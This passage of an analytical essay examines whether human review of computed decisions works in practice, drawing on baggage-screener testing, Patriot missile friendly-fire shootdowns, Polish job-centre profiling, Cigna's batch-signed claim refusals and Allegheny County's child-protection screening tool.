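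The fake threats must also be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it had placed the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such images may score well without being good at finding weapons. *Covert Testing*, an archived page of the US Transportation Security Administration, describes tens of thousands of threat images, with more added regularly. This variety makes the images harder to memorise but does not prevent clumsy placement.

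Screeners at that European airport detected 88% of projected threats, whereas *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. These figures come from different places and kinds of test, so the gap between them does not measure how much projected images inflate detection rates. It is still a reason not to assume that reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. Scores on planted errors do seem useful for comparing reviewers, because screeners who did better on projected images also did better when people tried to carry real prohibited items past them.

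Measuring attention takes far fewer planted errors than increasing it. Suppose two of the 42 files a clerk checks each day contain planted errors. Over fifty working days she will see 100 planted errors, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. Without planted errors, an office with a 0.5% error rate would need 20,000 files to get 100 errors, and someone would still have to identify them.

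Those two files would also raise the share of her files that contain errors from 0.5% to about 5%. That may not be enough to keep her alert, since untrained people in the laboratory can miss 40% or more of targets even when one image in ten contains one. To reach the 44% in Chen and Howe's experiments, the office would have to plant errors in about 18 of her 42 files, leaving her time for only 24 real ones. If she approved a planted refusal, the office would also need a dependable way to withdraw it before the letter went out.

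Threat image projection tests the person, whereas Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to mix questions with known answers into an oracle's work tests the AI. An organisation could do both, testing the reviewer by giving her deliberately wrong answers to questions that people can settle independently and seeing whether she rejects them. Approving them all would show that her approval offers no protection, while catching them would show that she checks the kind of answer people know how to check. The test can't cover advice that nobody can evaluate, because someone has to know that a planted answer is wrong. The experiment with the water bottle and the gun also gives little reason to expect that vigilance about one kind of error would extend to another.

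## The Patriot missile battery and the ten-second veto

Unlike a benefit clerk, who can let the queue grow when a file needs longer, the crew of an anti-missile battery has only until the missile arrives to check it. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. If so, their oversight may have failed because they had too little time to check that solution, rather than because they had grown careless.

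### Approving a launch and failing to stop one

Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies each track by its flight path and by whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself as friendly. Hawley (2017), who studied the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes two ways of running it in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop", and Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop", and Patriot fires unless the operator stops it.

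The difference matters most when time runs out. In semi-automatic mode, an unfinished check means no launch, and a real missile may get through. In automatic mode, an unfinished check means a launch, and a friendly pilot may die. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds on average to check a track, and the times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that she finishes within *t* seconds is

1 − exp(−*t*/20),

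which is 39% for ten seconds and 95% for a minute. If she recognises 80% of false tracks once she has finished, she will stop 31% of wrong launches with ten seconds and 76% with a minute. Even a perfect operator couldn't get above 39% with ten seconds.

Human Rights Watch observed in 2012 that operators of missile-defence systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's recommendation. Estimates for Patriot vary. A Patriot officer quoted by AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, says operators have "as little as 30 seconds". Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, but operators have only a small part of that time to decide. Cummings attributes her ten-second figure to a 2003 Army report, though she mistakenly dates the war to 2004. Ten seconds can't be a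 general limit, because the British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises that inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The battery sent an encrypted request for identification and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power, a fault the cockpit might not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

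The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

So this was an approval rather than a ten-second veto, because the missile would launch only if the crew acted. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so doing nothing would probably have saved it. But to the crew, waiting meant risking their own lives on the chance that the symbol was wrong, and nothing they could see suggested that it was. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew had causal power but not epistemic access.

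### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computer stayed in automatic mode. Patriot then couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in effect added an approval step.

On 2 April the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptors hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18. The director had approved the launch without realising it, either because he didn't know what his order would do or because he forgot under pressure.

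In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, describes what the crews saw, relying partly on unnamed sources. The track looked more credible than earlier false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself, and several batteries were tracking it. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors were launched before anyone checked.

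The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) also reports that two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. Agreement between neighbouring batteries was therefore poor evidence, because the presence of several radars caused the error.

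The operators' one real veto was to abort an interceptor in flight. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White's father said the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement in that time. Hawley considers this recommendation hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. Riggs reports that the crews were euphoric because their screens indicated they had destroyed a missile.

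### Four causes

In both incidents, the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft or displayed a false missile, and neither incident would have happened without that error. The Army had warnings of such errors. Ding reports that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

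The displays made errors harder to catch. Cummings calls them confusing and often incorrect, though the symbol for the Tornado was clear but wrong. Showing the target's speed next to its symbol would have helped with the F/A-18. A vice president of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that in a battle both operators have exactly the same display and work together to confirm targets. They could therefore catch each other's slips, but not an error in the display itself.

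Patriot crews had too little training, and it covered the wrong things. Hawley says the Army reduced both training time and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. According to Riggs, Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

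Finally, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so a Patriot operator who trusted the computer was following her training. In Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, students showed automation bias by following wrong instructions after researchers had warned them that the aid was fallible. Warning individual Patriot operators about bias would not have changed much while the doctrine stayed the same.

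The doctrine had a rationale. The MIT slides estimate that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If a missed missile kills 1,000 people and a wrong launch kills ten, a crew minimises expected deaths by firing whenever the probability that the missile is real exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. An operator who never vetoed a launch might then be reasoning correctly. But an anti-radiation missile threatens mainly the battery. If ten lives are at stake on each side, the threshold is 50%, so the argument for firing early is much weaker in the Tornado's case. Even with a threshold of 1%, a crew that has time to look up the target's speed should do so before firing.

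### The moral buffer

Cummings proposed, mainly with weapons in mind, that software can act as a moral buffer. An interface can make killing feel like operating a computer, because the victims are far away and appear only as symbols. People may also come to see the computer as the one acting. She cites pilots who ask about their flight software, "Why did it do that?" Her example of a bad design is a military planning tool whose help function is a cheerful cartoon dog.

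To show the effect of distance, she draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight. The shocks were fake and the authority was a man in the room, so applying the findings to software is a hypothesis.

The moral buffer explains little about the Patriot shootings. It weakens the reluctance to kill someone, and these crews thought they were shooting at missiles with nobody aboard. They were also defending themselves and the troops around them, so the consequences of a mistake did not feel remote. The sniper-detecting robot would be a better test of the idea, because a soldier who fires where the robot points knows that he may kill a person.

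Her worry about accountability fits the case better. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and that nobody had been charged or disciplined. That may well have been fair to the crew, but the people who had set the broad criteria and the doctrine weren't in the battery, and the crew's approval made the launch look like a decision made there.

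### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy defends its ships with a similar system, Aegis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can find, track and fire at a target by themselves while a person watches.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
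|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | Automatic engagement by default, under guidance from 2002 | Decisions by sailors |
| Identifying a track | Left to the computer in automatic mode | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that parts of the system may fail |
| Failure in the study | Crews accepted wrong classifications | A crew misread correct data |

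In 1988, the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending like an attacker. If the crew had relied on the computer more, the passengers might have lived. Ding notes that the display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so sailors had to work it out from successive readings during a fight. An engineer on the project had argued years earlier for displaying the rate of change.

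Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training shape how far people rely on a machine, and that neither approach is safe in itself. The first claim is plausible, but the two services have different missions, so comparing them is not a controlled test. The technology also matters, because Aegis lets sailors switch on several automatic functions separately, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. The Navy training manual that warns of faulty identification equipment dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had learned to use Aegis.

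The manual also shows that a sceptical doctrine helps little when decisions are rushed. It tells sailors who get no friendly reply to have other aircraft look at the contact. If time is short, they must assume it is an enemy, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

### Decayed or never workable

The Army came to rely on Patriot more as the system built up an apparently good record, roughly as early writers on AI risk would have predicted. Hawley recalls that when the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use automatic mode, because the computer handled ambiguous situations badly. In 1991 crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time for a person to direct each engagement. The apparent success led to complacency, and by 2002 automatic was the default.

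The military and Raytheon claimed that the Patriot had a success rate of up to 80% in that war, but according to NBC News Clone, congressional auditors later found that it had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. As predicted, reliance on the system grew with its reputation, even though its performance didn't justify that reputation.

However, the Army itself became less cautious. It wrote the guidance, shortened the training and chose the mode. There is no comparable evidence that individual operators checked tracks carefully at first and stopped after months of correct ones. Against a ballistic missile, a veto of a few seconds would have been nearly useless even on the first day.

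Ding goes further, arguing that even more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk substantially, because they would have had too little time and information to override the computer's classifications. That fits the F/A-18 case well. But Riggs reports two occasions on which crews in the same battalion held their fire. About 100 miles south of the battery that hit White, the second F/A-18 appeared as a missile on another battery's screens. That battery was farther from the apparent threat and had more time, and its officers examined the flight data despite orders to launch. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the first battery's screens. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders held fire, apparently because White's death had made them distrust their screens. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

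These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they suggest that a crew could realistically refuse when it had either time to check or good reason to doubt the computer. The Tornado crew had a minute and no good reason to doubt it, but more information and a different doctrine could have made their approval meaningful. In the F/A-18 case, the approval step failed because the person giving approval misunderstood what it would do, and too few seconds remained to correct the mistake.

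The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every launch. This gave the decision to someone with a wider view of the airspace, but Hawley says that getting approval often takes too long against ballistic missiles and that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. The Army also began to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that the same kinds of incident still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when operators met situations they had not trained for.

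## Two offices that signed off computed decisions: Polish job centres and a US health insurer

Unlike crews facing an incoming missile, job centres and insurers can hire more staff or let cases wait, so if their reviewers have only seconds for each case, somebody has usually planned the work that way. Polish job centres and the US health insurer Cigna both had people confirm very large numbers of computed decisions. The Polish scheme is useful for testing whether reviewers approve because they fear blame for refusing, and Cigna's for testing whether high volume turns approval into a formality.

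### How Poland sorted the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began to "profile" every unemployed person by putting them into one of three categories. The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the government presented the new software as objective, unlike counsellors' subjective assessments.

The software used the answers to 24 questions to calculate a person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness". It took eight answers, including age, sex, education and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor asked the other sixteen questions in an interview and ticked preset answers on the screen. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, and the total determined the person's profile.

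| Profile | "Employment potential" | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| First | Highest | A limited range, including subsidies for starting a business |
| Second | Average | The widest range |
| Third | Lowest | None of the regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that few offices ran |

About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, and most of them got no support. The second profile only made people eligible for programmes that were short of money, and counsellors then chose whom to help.

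The interview relied heavily on the counsellor's judgement. Counsellors asked people what they would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the preset answers included moving house, commuting more than an hour and a half each way and working without a contract. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people these answers, in case they tried to cheat. So if someone said they would accept a long commute for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as a yes.

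### The option that counsellors rarely used

Counsellors could change a profile after the software produced it. According to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

These two figures are compatible. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and a counsellor who profiled that many and changed 0.58% of the results would have changed one or two. About half of the counsellors had used the option, so not knowing about it is a poor explanation for the low rate.

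A better explanation is that changing a profile was more trouble than accepting it. Counsellors could accept the result without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change.

Counsellors had little time for each person. Researchers for a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that staff at one understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. Nationally, the average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

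The Polish rules put counsellors in much the same position as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's official, who leaves hard decisions to the system because only an override can get her into trouble. People could not appeal against their profile, and some did not know they had one. One man told the researchers that the counsellor had just started asking questions and that he had no idea what the profiles were. A counsellor who accepted a wrong profile would probably never hear about it.

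However, the low rate could be due to fear, the effort of writing a justification, or both. If that took five minutes, changing a profile used up most of an interview, which would discourage even a counsellor who wasn't afraid.

Counsellors could also disagree less openly by adjusting the answers. The list of reasons for difficulty finding work did not include homelessness, and one counsellor reported ticking "too much competition" for a person whose only problem was the lack of an address. Counsellors also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic scoring would have produced. Adjusting an answer needed no written justification, so it was the obvious choice for anyone who disagreed with the software but did not want to defend a change.

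Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska returned to the subject in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), using interviews, documents and statistics. They found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it invisibly. This supports the premise about blame fairly well, or at least the broader claim that people avoid refusals they have to justify. It also weakens the conclusion that the software decided everything, because a counsellor who chooses the answers with a profile in mind has decided the case herself. The interviews don't establish how often this happened. The workaround didn't necessarily help the unemployed either, because they could not see or correct what the counsellor had ticked.

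In a later paper on the same scheme, *How Context Matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska identifies factors in policy, organisation, professional practice and technology that shaped this oversight. If she is right, training counsellors about automation bias would leave several causes in place. Removing the warning, or asking counsellors for written reasons for a sample of the profiles they accepted, might have been more useful.

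The scheme lasted until 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that civil society groups and Poland's data protection authority had criticised it before it started. The law gave people no right to learn how the software reached its result or to demand human intervention, and the ministry refused to publish the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. GISWatch counts the government's eventual decision to scrap profiling as a successful human rights intervention. The counsellors' doubts would have been hard to see in the official figures, because when staff correct a system by adjusting what they type into it, they may help the person in front of them, but a ministry that looks at the override rate will conclude that almost nothing is wrong.

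### How Cigna refused claims in bulk

Cigna's reviewers were doctors, whom the company calls medical directors. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation that used internal documents and interviews with former employees to examine how these doctors handled one class of claims.

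Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it would pay for each, and called it PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. When a claim arrived, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically, and if not, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, who signed. Former employees said the directors signed in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. The documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

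One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected that he lacked vitamin D. The test confirmed that he did. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

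Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX refusal. If people with wrongly refused claims appeal no more often than others, appeals can correct at most 5% of the errors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a statement that Hilton quotes in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025), Cigna added that the review happens only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna refuses a claim. It also said the process is an industry standard and uses neither AI nor an algorithm.

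The point about treatment is fair, because nobody went without a blood test as a result of PXDX. A fixed list that sorts claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the label matters less, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the list's results as easily as those of a neural network. As for the industry standard, ProPublica notes that the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims but do not reject payment on medical grounds in this way.

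### The time budget

A reviewer who handles *n* cases in eight hours without a break has an average of 28,800/*n* seconds for each.

| Cases a day | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 48 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 28.8 seconds |
| 10,000 | 2.9 seconds |
| 24,000 | 1.2 seconds |

The Polish counsellors were near the second row. At 1,000 cases a day, a doctor might be able to check that the diagnosis on a claim really doesn't match the procedure, but she could not read the patient's history. At 10,000, she could do little more than confirm that a claim was on the screen.

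Cheryl Dopke, the busiest Cigna director in the documents, refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Over about forty working days that is roughly 3,000 a day, which would have left her about nine and a half seconds per claim if she had done nothing else. At the doctors' average of 1.2 seconds per claim, all 121,000 would have taken her about forty hours. The volume made a proper review impossible, but it doesn't explain an average as low as 1.2 seconds. If that figure is right, the doctors used only a small part of the little time they had.

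With more doctors, Cigna could have spent longer on every claim. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 78 full-time doctors over two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient.

At Cigna, batch signing largely created the high volume of refusals, whereas the early argument assumed that volume was imposed on reviewers. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. Batch signing made refusals cheap enough to issue for these tests in large numbers. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding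 the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per refusal, and they added it.

That saving might have paid for some checking. If an hour of a doctor's time costs $200, an illustrative figure, five minutes costs about $17. Spending five minutes on each file would have left most of the $135, unless it also brought back the other costs of the usual route. In Poland, by contrast, the software didn't determine how many people were unemployed. The government added profiling to the counsellors' duties without improving the staffing, so the caseload did limit the time they could give each person.

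### What the courts have decided about the signatures

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their health plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that Cigna had left the decision to the PXDX system. Cigna replied that its doctors used the system, so the doctors had decided.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans, as written, do not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes the button". His reasoning is close to the distinction between controlling an outcome and formally approving it. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

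Cigna won other parts of the motion. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six patients had never had a claim go through PXDX. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* points out that plaintiffs can have difficulty proving that an algorithm handled their claims. That also makes later correction less reliable, since people who don't know how a decision was made are less able to challenge it.

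The facts remain in dispute. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PXDX to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company says that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a refusal, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Muney had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

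Evidence that could settle this now exists, but no trial has taken place. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) earlier that month had removed a third patient from the case, leaving two named plaintiffs. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to seek permission to represent a larger class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

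The patients cite a California statute as requiring a competent licensed physician to make any refusal on grounds of medical necessity. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with the state's rules. After the 2025 ruling, the law firm Reed Smith reported that more states were proposing laws on the use of AI in reviewing claims. Cigna says PXDX isn't AI, so whether such laws cover it could depend on how they define AI, but a law that requires a doctor to decide doesn't depend on that definition.

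### Agreement and deference

The override rate of 0.58% in Poland does not prove rubber-stamping, because it counts only the disagreements on which reviewers acted and does not show why they accepted the other results. A reviewer may agree with a result, meaning that she would have reached it herself, or she may defer, meaning that she lets it stand although she would have reached a different one had she judged the case alone.

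Suppose reviewers working alone would reach a different result from the system in a share *s* of cases. They override a share *o* of all cases, and only where they would have differed. The share of disagreements in which the system's result stands is then

1 − *o*/*s*.

The Polish *o* is 0.58%, but *s* is unknown, and the answer depends on it almost entirely.

| Profiles that counsellors alone would have decided differently | Share of those in which the software's profile stands |
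|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 20% | 97% |

The same override rate can therefore occur whether reviewers defer to the system almost completely or hardly at all. Telling which requires other evidence, such as cases the system is known to have got wrong, the time spent on each case, or second judgements by people who have not seen the system's result.

For Poland, the first row is hard to believe, because it would require counsellors to agree with the software about 99.4% of people, on qualities as vague as job readiness. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the software relied on unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and used a formula that followed prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. If even 10% of the profiles were wrong, changing 0.58% of all profiles could have corrected at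 most about one error in seventeen. According to a seminar notice from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, *Human in the loop*, Sztandar-Sztanderska has evidence that staff relied too heavily on the algorithm.

But the Polish rate is harder to interpret for two reasons. Counsellors who adjusted the answers got the profile they wanted without an override, so there was less deference than the table indicates. And even where a counsellor would have chosen a different profile, the computed one was not necessarily wrong, because nobody had an independent measure of "employment potential" to compare it with.

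Interview times don't help much either. Counsellors spent the five minutes asking questions, which could have meant learning more about a person than the software recorded or just ticking boxes. The best test would have been to have a second counsellor assess a random sample of people without running the software. That would give a direct estimate of *s*, though some of the differences would arise only because counsellors also disagree with each other.

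Cigna's internal spreadsheet counts refusals, but nobody has reported an override rate, meaning how often a director declined to sign one. Even a signing rate of 100% would prove little by itself. Muney said the list simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and if that is true, a careful doctor would also have signed nearly all of them.

Here the time per case is much better evidence. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through five words in 1.2 seconds. The average could still include some real checking. If doctors signed 95% of refusals at a rate of fifty in ten seconds, an overall average of 1.2 seconds would leave about 20 seconds for each of the remaining 5%. But if the figure is accurate, the doctors can't have looked meaningfully at most claims, though they may have examined some. They were then rubber-stamping even if every refusal was correct.

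Time per case doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong. The outside doctor judged that van Terheyden's was, but his case is known only because he was unusually persistent. A better estimate would come from outside doctors reading the records behind a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If they would have paid 10% of a sample of 500, the true rate would probably be within about three percentage points of that. At 10%, 30,000 of the 300,000 refusals in two months would have been wrong. Cigna could also test its directors by giving them some claims that outside doctors had already found payable and counting how many they refused.

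Green (2022) argues that governments should require evidence of this kind before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show empirically that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit both to democratic review. Green worries that without such evidence, rules requiring human oversight let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. Poland could have tested its proposed oversight in a few job centres before 2014.

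### Scrutiny that was never there

Neither office fits well with the pattern the early writers expected, in which people check an adviser's output carefully at first and then stop as they come to trust it.

In Poland, the ministry reported the 0.58% rate in 2015, about a year after profiling began, so the rate was low almost from the start. Interviews may have become shorter between 2014 and 2015, but the published figures are hard to compare because one is an average for a single month and the other is a share for the following year. The initial rush to profile everyone already registered would also have affected the earlier figure. The counsellors remained critical of the software but let its results stand anyway, which suggests that a system can become autonomous in practice without its users trusting it.

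The government had introduced profiling partly to reduce the influence of individual counsellors, so a low override rate could look like success. Officials and unnamed experts had already made the most important choices when they set the questions and the points. Mazur compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply and found discrepancies that went well beyond technical adaptation and pointed to political decisions. On that evidence, control passed from the counsellors mainly to the ministry, which exercised it through the software.

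Cigna's process was faster still, and no period of careful review seems to have come before it. The company had paid many low-cost claims without anyone looking at them. With PXDX, it began refusing those that didn't match the list, still without examining them, and added a doctor's signature because a refusal on medical grounds needed one. A former executive who helped conceive the system said that some colleagues thought it might be in a legal grey zone, but that the legal department approved it. Each director received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly she had cleared her PXDX cases, and anyone who stopped to read the files would have looked slow.

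## A child-protection hotline where staff resisted wrong scores

The best evidence against the prediction that approval becomes a formality probably comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there rejected their software's strongest recommendation 39% of the time, while Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles their software produced. Both groups had to justify these decisions in writing. A fault also caused the hotline's software to display some wrong scores, so researchers could check whether staff followed them.

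### What the tool shows

People call the hotline when they suspect that somebody is abusing or neglecting a child. The county must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains how the first version of the tool worked. It took more than 100 facts about each child from county records, including earlier reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental-health care. It then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the probability that somebody would report the child again within two years if it didn't.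 The tool turned these into scores from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child on the report. The current version predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, this was only a default, and a supervisor could still decide not to investigate. The county says that supervisors make all these decisions on the advice of the call screeners. But De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) write in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the screeners decide, and need a supervisor's approval only to drop a flagged report.

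The tool gives only a number for most reports, as APACHE does, but for flagged reports it proposes a decision, like the benefit clerk's program.

### An accidental experiment

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Some of its database searches wrongly returned zero, so it could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the records and compared them with the scores staff had seen up to December 2017. Most pairs of scores were the same or close, but some were far apart. The error let the researchers study a real hotline where staff had seen wrong scores, which nobody could ethically have set up on purpose.

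Among reports with the same displayed score, staff investigated those with correct scores and those with wrong scores at different rates, so they were not simply following the number on the screen.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11–15 | Around 30% |
| All flagged reports | 66% |
| Reports flagged by mistake | 57% |

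Later decisions suggest that staff had good reason to go against the mistakenly low scores. After an investigation, the county decides whether to offer services to the family, and the investigators cannot see the score. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

The evidence that staff resisted is weaker for mistaken flags, since they still investigated most of those reports. But they would probably have investigated many of them anyway. According to the county's figures, staff investigated 47% of reports that scored high but not high enough to be flagged. A rough comparison with that somewhat different set of reports suggests that a mistaken flag raised the investigation rate by about ten percentage points.

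In a later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They found "a slight tendency of automation bias" in flagged cases. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The same analysis gives a reason for caution. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for reports whose score was too low as for reports with the same correct score and no error. A falsely low score would hardly make staff more likely to investigate, so the affected families probably differed in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the errors were not random. A false zero changes a score only if the true value was not zero, which tends to mean that the family had a history. Staff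 may have been responding to that history without suspecting that the score was wrong.

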